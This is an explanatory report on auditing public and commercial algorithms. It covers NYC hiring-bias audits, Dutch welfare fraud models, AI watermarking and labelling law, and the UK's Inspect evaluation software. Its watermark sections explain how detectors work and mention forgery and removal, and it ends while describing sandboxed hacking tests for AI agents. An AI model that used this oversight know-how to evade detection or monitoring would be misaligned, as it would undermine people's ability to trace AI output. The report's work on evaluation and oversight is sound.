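While the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was drafting its rules, it received a comment objecting that an audit based only on impact ratios equates bias with any difference in scores between groups. The objection has merit. If a smaller share of female than male applicants had the licence a job required, a tool that checked licences correctly would produce a low ratio. The employer might still have to justify requiring the licence, but the ratio alone wouldn't show that the software had treated anyone unfairly.

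A good ratio can also hide unfair treatment. The scoring rate measures only the share of a group that scores above the median, but an employer with many applicants may interview only the top few. If half the men and half the women scored above the median, the ratio would be 1.00 even if all of the top 5 percent were men. In the terms of Singapore's guidance, the law requires a parity test but not a complementary perturbation test.

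The required audit covers only race, ethnicity and sex. The first algorithmic hiring bias case that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled, in 2023, concerned age. The company, iTutorGroup, had used a system that automatically rejected older applicants, and it paid $365,000 to settle the case. An audit limited to the city's required categories could have missed this bias.

Wright and colleagues prefer the more accurate term "disparate impact audit". The ratio is best used as a quick first check to help an auditor decide where to look further. The audits would be more useful to applicants if employers also had to publish the same figures for human recruiters, since someone who avoids the software might face a more biased person.

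### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

New York State's Comptroller audited how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested how those complaints were handled. They called 311, the city's general hotline, with complaints about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that advises employers on bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

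The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's check of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, but they found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Some companies may have had several of these problems, so the count doesn't show that more than half were at fault. All 32 had already appeared in lists of employers with published audits, so the comparison is good evidence of how carefully DCWP read audits but doesn't cover employers that posted none.

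DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point carries little weight because few complaints could reach the department and an outsider can learn little from a missing audit. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. But it declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

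Wright and colleagues say the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. The law lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and doesn't say that someone must complain first, which favours the Comptroller's reading. However, it sets out no procedure for discovering violations.

DCWP became much more active in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). In September he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and the mayor planned to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. DCWP also issued a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that harm workers or consumers. WilmerHale mentions Local Law 144 among the laws DCWP enforces, but the largest case WilmerHale describes,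 a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. That settlement lets workers send records of their trips directly to DCWP's new division, which can check them for violations. To investigate hiring software, DCWP would have to get records from the employer, because applicants have no record of how the employer weighed their scores.

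## Public registers and outside audits of Dutch welfare algorithms

In 2022, the Dutch government launched a public Algorithm Register to try to show people which algorithms it uses. It had a strong reason to do so after a 2019 scandal over the treatment of parents who received childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly suspected many of them of fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the authorities had used a machine-learning model to help choose which parents to investigate.

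### What a register entry contains

Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, an algorithm the city tested for selecting welfare applications to investigate, shows what the register records. The Algorithm Register's English version has the odd title *Researchworthiness* because it was machine-translated.

| Field | What Amsterdam's entry contains |
|---|---|
| Category | "Impactful algorithms", a separate category from high-risk AI systems |
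| Status and dates | Out of use; ended September 2023; start date blank |
| Contact | An email address |
| Goal and impact | To prevent both unlawful payments and needless investigations |
| Considerations | The model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff |
| Human intervention | One employee checks each flagged application, a second investigates and a third decides |
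| Risk management | The assessments the city carried out, including one on human rights |
| Data | Types of data, such as housing, income and assets |
| Technical design | The same text as under "Considerations" |

Amsterdam's register entry shows that the model used 15 pieces of data, but not how much each one counted. The entry is also out of date. The city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after abandoning the project, but the text still describes the pilot as under way and gives none of its results. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), considers Amsterdam one of the register's better contributors.

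The UK government has its own template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record begins with a short summary for the public. A longer section covers who is responsible for the tool, why they use it, how it feeds into decisions, which model and data it uses, and its risks. It also covers who supplied the tool and how people can appeal, which Amsterdam's entry leaves out.

*AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini) compares 27 transparency initiatives and presents a template that officials, journalists and citizens in any country could use. The template covers systems that governments have discontinued, because a record of failures can help others avoid repeating them. An entry for Smart Check that followed the template would have to explain why the city stopped it.

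The EU's AI Act sets up a European database where public bodies will have to register the high-risk systems they use. These include systems that assess eligibility for welfare benefits. The public won't be able to see entries on policing and migration. The duties for new high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

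### How much is missing from the Dutch register

The best count comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The Court asked 70 organisations to list the AI systems they used or had experimented with. They listed 433, of which only 22 (5 percent) were in the public register.

That percentage exaggerates the gap, because most of the 433 were experiments or discontinued systems, and not every system had to be in the register. The full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), puts the number in use at 120. But even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register covered less than a fifth of them.

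The Court relied on the organisations' own answers without checking them. The organisations rated only 30 systems as high-risk, and the Court noted that they had an incentive to choose a lower rating because high-risk systems will have to meet stricter rules. For 35 percent of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether the system met expectations, so a register couldn't provide that information either.

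The register has grown since then. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the interior ministry reported 1,000 registered algorithms in September 2025, up from 675 in January. Security.NL's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wil verplicht algoritmeregister voor publieke sector* later reported 1,369. These totals don't show how complete the register is, because nobody knows how many algorithms Dutch public bodies use.

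The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) reported that the tax administration had 84 impactful algorithms in June 2025 and had published 35 entries. A month later, the justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025) reported that organisations under the justice and asylum ministries had published 14 high-risk systems and impactful algorithms and had 18 left to publish. Some of the missing information will probably stay secret. Tweakers' *Minister van Justitie* reports that the justice minister thinks full publication could undermine criminal investigations in exceptional cases.

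Local government and independent agencies had larger gaps in registration. When the register held about 1,000 algorithms, more than half of municipalities and over three quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing, according to Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*. Almost all the registered algorithms lacked an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Kabinet moet haast maken met regels voor AI, zegt waakhond AP*, the AP also suspects that some organisations register AI systems as ordinary algorithms, which face looser rules. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that entries are still incomplete and that algorithms bought from suppliers are a blind spot.

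The AP wants a law that makes registration compulsory. The interior ministry decided in 2025 that it was too early for one. It preferred to develop standards that independent auditors could check, and it asked the central government's internal auditors to test the register's quality and completeness. A legal duty would probably help most with the bodies that have registered nothing, but it wouldn't fix an entry like Amsterdam's unless someone also checked the text against the facts.

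### How reporters obtained Rotterdam's fraud model

In 2023, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an audit of Rotterdam's welfare model that was much more detailed than a register entry. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used the model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year it selected those with the highest scores for investigation, about 1,000 people on average. Some only had to provide documents such as bank statements. Others had home visits, during which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

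Reporters sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam first gave them the model's training code, a list of its variables and their importance, evaluations of its performance and a handbook for the city's data scientists. After more than a year of further requests and negotiation, the city also handed over the trained model. Lighthouse had contacted dozens of cities, and no other disclosed as much.

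Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. It instead sent a web file with charts of each variable, and the reporters found real training records in the file's code. The records had no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by mistake. Feathers (2023) stresses in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming, so other reporters can't count on repeating this audit elsewhere.

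### Whom the Rotterdam model scored as riskier

The model used 315 variables, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. Each of its 500 decision trees made up to nine checks on a person's data, such as whether the person was female, and produced a value. The program combined the 500 values into a risk score between 0 and 1. With the model file, the reporters could feed in a table of people and get a score for each.

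They ran both bias tests that Singapore's guidance recommends. For the parity test, they compared different groups' scores in the training data. For the perturbation test, they scored one copy of the data with everyone changed to a man and another with everyone changed to a woman, then did the same for the other variables. They treated a score as high-risk if it fell in the range of the top 10 percent of scores in the training data.

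Age had the largest effect of any single variable, with younger people scoring higher. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score when only sex differed. When the reporters changed all the variables on Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score as people with good Dutch.

Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7 in the real data, but by a factor of only 1.09 when the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else. Most of the over-representation therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

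Lighthouse found that its profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as its profile of a single Dutch man to be flagged. The reporters built these profiles partly from characteristics they already knew would raise or lower the score, so the figure describes an extreme contrast rather than how migrant mothers were treated on average.

The model was only 50 percent better at finding violations than random selection, by the city's own evaluation, which may make its biases harder to defend. Random checks found violations, including honest mistakes, in about 21 percent of cases. On the simplest reading, the model would have been right about 32 percent of the time, and about two thirds of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong. Age mattered most to the score, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about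 880.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified the biases in advance by examining the categories the model used. A list of inputs would certainly have raised suspicions about sex and language. It couldn't have shown the size of the effects, or always their direction. Turkish speakers, for example, were under-represented in the high-risk group. People with the language code "0" were over-represented, and the city itself didn't know what the code meant.

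Even with the model, the reporters couldn't tell whether it made more mistakes about women than about men, because the city withheld the records of who had broken the rules. Those records would have been an imperfect measure anyway, since a group that investigators had targeted more often would have more recorded violations.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. The model's code contained a script to check whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

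### Amsterdam's tests for fairness

Amsterdam built Smart Check to assess new welfare applications, hoping it would lead to fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than human caseworkers. It used 15 variables, none of which recorded an applicant's sex or ethnicity, and a type of model designed to let staff see why it had flagged someone. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

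Working with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, Lighthouse Reports investigated the project and published the results in 2025. The city supplied code and documents straight away. It couldn't legally share data on individual applicants, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. These totals included data on whether flagged applications warranted investigation, which the reporters had lacked in Rotterdam.

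With outcomes, an auditor can measure fairness in several ways. Lighthouse gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Question | Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the group does the model flag? | Statistical parity | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| What share of the group does it flag wrongly? | False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| What share of those who did nothing wrong does it flag? | False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
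| What share of those it flags did nothing wrong? | False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

For every 100 applicants in each group, the model flags 53 non-Dutch applicants, 18 of them wrongly, and 35 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants do worse on the last one because a larger share of their flags are mistakes. New York's impact ratio is based on the first measure, which doesn't account for whether the flags are correct.

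Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear an equal burden of needless investigations. The choice was reasonable given how distressing an investigation can be, but it was political as well as technical. If groups differ in how many applications truly need investigation, an imperfect model generally can't be equal on every measure. But a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse overstates the trade-off when it argues that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. A perfect model would flag nobody wrongly in either group, though it would still flag the groups at different rates.

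The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a citizen council on work and welfare. It gave input on the algorithm's design and use, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). The council objected to the project, but the city went ahead. Fairness tests can't settle whether a city should score welfare applicants at all, and the people concerned deserve a say in that decision.

### Why Amsterdam stopped the pilot

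Before using Smart Check on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

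The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applications that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. It did the reverse for applications that had not warranted investigation. The retrained model had almost equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

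In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the revised model checked all incoming applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Three months is a fairly short test, so chance may explain part of the reversal. The model also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem barely changed. It had failed both at its main purpose and on fairness, and in November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

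The model probably flagged too many people because more than half the applications in its training data had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of people flagged. Lighthouse found the reversed bias harder to explain.

The city ran the reporters' tests itself, so the reporters had to trust its figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports, although the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The arrangement was slow and imperfect, but it let outsiders test a model against real outcomes without seeing anyone's personal file, and other cities could copy it.

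### How state audit offices examine algorithms

State audit offices can usually demand records that reporters have to negotiate for. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* set out a framework and tried it on three algorithms. The framework's five perspectives are governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls (such as who can change the software), and ethics.

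In 2022, the Court used its framework to assess nine algorithms at nine organisations. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) explains that the Court chose them through a risk analysis. They ranged from a simple program that helped send traffic fines to the right address to one that partly automated decisions on housing benefit. Six of the nine failed to meet basic requirements, according to *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022). Because the Court looked for risky cases, the result doesn't mean that two thirds of all government algorithms would fail. The Court also found that withdrawing an algorithm can be risky. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible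 misuse.

The UK's National Audit Office has published an AI auditing catalogue with the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. It lists the risks at each stage of a system's life, with checklists of what a public body should have done about them. The stages cover governance, data, model development, evaluation before launch, later changes and monitoring in use. A helper tool sets out the controls an auditor should expect and helps collect the evidence.

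In Rotterdam, an auditor working this way would ask for the bias test results and discover that the city had a script for the tests but hadn't run it. In Amsterdam, she would compare the model's results before and after the reweighting, then check whether the city had monitored the pilot and acted on what it found. Amsterdam did well on that last point, since it measured the new biases and stopped the pilot. A checklist is less helpful for deciding whether the city had chosen the right measure of fairness.

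### What affected people can do with the information

A welfare applicant in Amsterdam can learn from the register that the city tried out Smart Check, which kinds of data it used and where to send questions. This is enough to request documents or raise the matter with a city councillor, but it doesn't tell her whether the model flagged her application. Outside auditors found that people in Rotterdam also had no way to tell whether their city's algorithm had flagged them, according to the WIRED story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website.

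An audit of the model can help people show a pattern of discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination to select people as high-risk because of their language, so a group in Rotterdam could cite the finding about Dutch proficiency in a complaint. The finding doesn't prove that poor Dutch put a particular woman on the list, so for her own case she would also need her score and the data behind it. She could then correct any errors, and the city could rerun the model with only her language skills changed.

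Even that record may not help her much if the city approves her benefits. She would have no refusal to appeal, though she might have gone through a needless home visit. Amsterdam's chosen measure of fairness counts these cases, but only as a share of a group.

Public agencies still use automated risk selection, and those with very large caseloads consider it essential, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2026). The government is examining whether to change administrative law to strengthen the duty to be open about algorithmic decisions, according to its letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament. The most useful change for individuals would be a duty to tell them when an algorithm has selected them for investigation, since few people will request a record they have no reason to think exists.

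## Marks and labels on AI-generated content

Someone who sees a photo on social media often doesn't know who made it, so any information about its origin has to be attached to the photo. Since August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required many companies that offer generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) to include such information in what their systems produce.

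DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, which embeds a signal that software can detect, from labelling, which tells people in a visible notice that AI made the content. A social media platform usually needs to detect a mark before it can add a label automatically. The two main kinds of mark are a signed record attached to the file and a statistical pattern in the content itself.

### How a signed record works

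The best-known signed records are Content Credentials. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press, oversees the standard. According to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database, a record can show which camera took a picture or video, which program someone edited it with, or which AI tool made it.

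Suppose someone uses an AI image generator to make a picture of a flooded street.

1. The generator writes a record stating that AI made the picture and naming the tool.
2. It adds a hash of the picture, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel would change the hash.
3. The company behind the generator signs the record with a secret key. It attaches a certificate that ties the company's name to a matching public key.
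4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with the public key, and checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate.

If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program can add its own signed entry, so the viewer sees a short history. A hash that doesn't match means the file has changed since the last signature.

A valid signature proves that a particular company signed this record for this file. The viewer still has to trust that the company recorded the truth. Similarly, a camera's signature on a real photograph is good evidence that the picture came from that camera, but the photographer could have staged the scene.

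"Tamper-evident" is a more accurate description of the records than the Post's "tamperproof", because software can detect a change to a record but not its removal. Metadata, information stored alongside the content in a file, can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload the file, according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. If a platform discards the record when someone uploads a picture of a flooded street, its users see no sign that the picture ever had a record.

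### How a text watermark works

Text pasted into an email can't carry a signed record, so the mark has to be in the words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the "green list" method for this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Before each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

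Before the model chooses each token, the watermarking program combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number, and uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, and the model chooses as usual. The program makes a new split for each token, but the same previous token and key always produce the same split.

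The effect depends on how predictable the next word is. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, raising the green word's score by 2 would give it an 88 percent chance of being chosen over the red one. But if a red word had a 99.9 percent chance and the only alternatives were green, its chance would fall only to 99.3 percent. The text therefore still makes sense, but the watermark is weak where the wording is nearly fixed, as in a quotation from a statute.

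A detector doesn't need the model. As *WaterJudge* (2024) explains, someone who knows how the system splits text into tokens and how it makes the lists can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. A human writer doesn't know which tokens are green, so she will use about as many as chance would predict. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and g is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones, then

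z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

The surplus is more than four times the typical fluctuation, which is strong evidence of a watermark. Longer texts need a proportionally smaller surplus. To exceed a z of 4, a 50-token text needs at least 40 green tokens (80 percent), while a 1,000-token text needs at least 564 (about 56 percent).

### False alarms among millions of texts

With a threshold of z = 4, the formula predicts that a detector will wrongly flag about 32 in every million human texts, or about 320 if it checks 10 million.

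Suppose the 10 million texts are essays that students wrote themselves, and another 1,000 students handed in essays from a watermarked chatbot. Even if the detector caught all 1,000, about a quarter of the students it flagged would be innocent. If only 100 students had used the chatbot, about three quarters would be innocent. To judge how likely it is that a flagged student cheated, a teacher therefore needs to know roughly how common cheating is, as well as z.

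A threshold of z = 5 would cut false alarms to about three in 10 million, but a 200-token text would then need 136 green tokens to be flagged, so the detector would miss more of the watermarked essays. False alarms are also likely to be more common than the formula predicts. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the z test is imprecise and flags more unmarked text than it should. The formula treats each token as a separate coin flip, but the original method makes green lists of a fixed size, so the colours of different tokens aren't fully independent.

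### The SynthID trial on 20 million responses

Google DeepMind tested a different text watermark, SynthID-Text, on users of its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that chooses each token through a small knockout tournament. In a simple version, the program draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. Three functions, which depend on a secret key and the last four tokens, each give every candidate a 0 or 1.

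The candidates compete in pairs. The first function decides the first round, the second the semi-finals and the third the final, with ties settled at random. The winner becomes the next token. The researchers generally used 30 rounds instead of three. With two candidates in each match, every token is as likely to win as it would be without the watermark, averaged over the random values. To check a text, the detector recalculates the values of its tokens and averages them, because watermarked text tends to have a higher average than other text.

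In the live trial, Google sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02 percent, which chance could easily explain. In a smaller test, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference.

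The live trial is good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably worsen a chatbot's answers, but it didn't measure how often a detector could recognise those answers after people had edited and shared them. The researchers tested detection separately, on smaller, publicly available models. Their main comparison allowed the detector to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked texts, or 100,000 in every 10 million. That rate is acceptable for comparing two methods, but it is far too high to justify accusing a student of using AI.

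Google then put SynthID-Text into Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues believed this was the first large-scale use of such a watermark. Google also has SynthID watermarks for images, audio and video. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on SynthID.

### What a missing mark means

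If a detector finds no watermark in a text, that doesn't prove a person wrote it. The text may come from a company that uses a different watermark or none, or from a model that someone runs on their own computer. Editing and paraphrasing also weaken watermarks. A positive result needs some caution too, because people can forge a watermark on text that the model didn't write.

Dathathri and colleagues discuss two other ways to detect AI text. One is to train a classifier to recognise the style of AI writing. This works without the company that made the model cooperating, but such classifiers do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers more often. The other is for the company to store everything its model writes and search that record for matches to the text being checked, which is bad for users' privacy.

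An overseer may also want to know whether a company really watermarks its model's text. The company's own detector can't settle this for anyone who doubts the company. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), which covers testing a commercial model from outside, describes a test that Gloaguen and colleagues devised for green-list watermarks. The tester has the model make the same uncertain choice many times, for example between several fruits, while varying the few words just before the choice and the text further back. A green-list watermark depends only on the nearby words, so when those stay the same, it should push the choice in the same direction whatever the earlier text.

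This test can give a false positive, because a model may have a natural preference that looks exactly like a watermark. It can also miss a real watermark, because some systems switch the watermark off when the same few words recur. A negative result is therefore weak grounds for accusing a company of lying.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to make sure that software can detect the systems' text, images, audio and video as AI-generated. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must label deepfakes, which the European Commission describes as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

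The exceptions are fairly broad. A newspaper doesn't have to label an AI-drafted article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. There is also an exception for standard editing, such as correcting spelling, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). DLA Piper says that content counts as unrealistic if it defies physics or shows creatures unknown to biology, so a picture of a dragon shouldn't need a deepfake label.

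These duties began on 2 August 2026. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, systems on the market before then have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply. Its premise is that no single marking technique is good enough in most cases, so signatories generally have to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio and video. The combination makes sense because the metadata carries more information, while the watermark may survive if the metadata is lost. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA currently meets the code's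 criteria for signed metadata, although the code doesn't name it.

For free-form text, the code requires only a watermark, and only if the text is longer than 200 tokens. It accepts that the watermark may be less reliable on shorter passages than on very long ones. To compensate, it lets companies restrict the text detector to verified experts. This should reduce careless accusations, but teachers and local reporters may be unable to check a text themselves.

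There are no generally recognised benchmarks for marks yet. Until there are, companies can show compliance through their own documented tests, which the authorities may review. To check the results independently, an authority would have to repeat some of those tests, preferably on files that have passed through ordinary apps and platforms.

The European Commission listed 103 signatories to the code's section for providers on 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image generator Midjourney wasn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

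### How California's law differs

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to generative AI services with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Their providers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free public tool that detects content made by their own systems. The National Law Review notes that the act doesn't cover text.

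| | European Union, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark content | Providers of generative AI systems | Providers with over one million monthly visitors or users |
| Content covered | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Visible notice | Deployers label deepfakes and some text on public matters | Providers offer users the option |
| Online platforms | Article 50 doesn't make them preserve or display marks | From January 2027, large platforms must detect and show provenance data |
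| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | $5,000 per violation |

The figure for California comes from AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). Only state authorities can enforce the act, so a person deceived by an unmarked deepfake can't sue the company under it. Further duties will take effect in 2027 and 2028 for websites that host AI models for download and for makers of cameras and recorders.

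### Whether platforms show the labels

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested how well the big platforms label AI content. In its first audit, published in October 2025, it made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools. TikTok labelled videos from its in-app generator but no other AI videos.

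Part of the problem is that platforms don't always display the information they have. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped build C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved.

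| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images |

Whether an AI-generated file was recognised depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform. Some failures occurred because the tools used incompatible marks. Meta AI described its images as AI-made in an IPTC metadata field, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*.

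These audits are a fairly generous test, because Indicator used tools from large companies that had promised to support labelling. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that leaves no mark. The audits also don't show how often platforms mistakenly label real photographs, which matters to journalists when people dismiss their genuine footage as fake.

Public detectors could help when a platform shows no label. Within days after the new laws took effect, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for such tools at 13 companies that seemed large enough for California's law to apply. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated public detector, and that only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. The researchers estimated the companies' size from web traffic, so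 the missing tools suggest violations but don't prove them. Some companies may also have added or improved detectors since the test.

A viewer who finds a suspicious picture might have to try a different detector for every company that could have made it. A label on the post would be far more useful. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep provenance data rather than remove it, show it, and let users view or download it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). The requirement addresses the failure Indicator found most often, and anyone can check compliance by repeating Indicator's audit with files whose origin they know.

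## Inspect, a government's software for testing models

Anyone with a few social media accounts can repeat Indicator's audit of labels, but it is much harder for an outsider to test whether a model could break into a company's network. That requires realistic tasks, a safe place to run them and a way to score thousands of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, wrote Inspect for this purpose and released it as free, open-source software in spring 2024.

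### How Inspect runs a simple test

The online documentation for AISI's Inspect software starts with an example based on the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether a person can tell when someone else holds a false belief. The evaluation has three main parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

The dataset is a table of questions and target answers. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, and there is a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and then Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. Where will Hannah look for it? The target is "pantry".

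The solver is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply. This example chains three solvers, which prompt the model to reason step by step, collect its answer, and then have it criticise and improve that answer.

The scorer compares the final answer with the target. The model might reply that Hannah will go to the pantry because she put the sweater there herself. This answer is correct but doesn't match the target word for word, so Inspect has a language model judge whether the two agree. Inspect saves the questions, answers and scores in a log that the tester can browse.

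To run the same test on another company's model, the tester changes the model's name in a one-line command and supplies an API key for that company. This requires only black-box access. If she has a model's weights, she can also test it on her own computer.

Inspect can't check whether the questions are any good. Hannah moved the sweater herself, so a model can answer correctly just by tracking the sweater. A question about where Noah will look would test false beliefs better, because he left before Hannah moved it.

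### How Inspect tests an agent

To test an AI agent, the evaluator also needs tools for the agent to use and a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment where the agent can run commands without affecting other systems. Many tests of hacking skill are "capture the flag" tasks, in which the evaluator hides a secret string, the flag, in a simulated system and the agent has to find it by exploiting a weakness.

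Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, used Inspect to run Cybench, a public set of 40 such tasks from hacking competitions. One attempt goes like this:

1. Inspect starts a sandbox containing a Linux system and gives the agent its instructions.
2. The model writes down some reasoning and a command. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and sends back the result.
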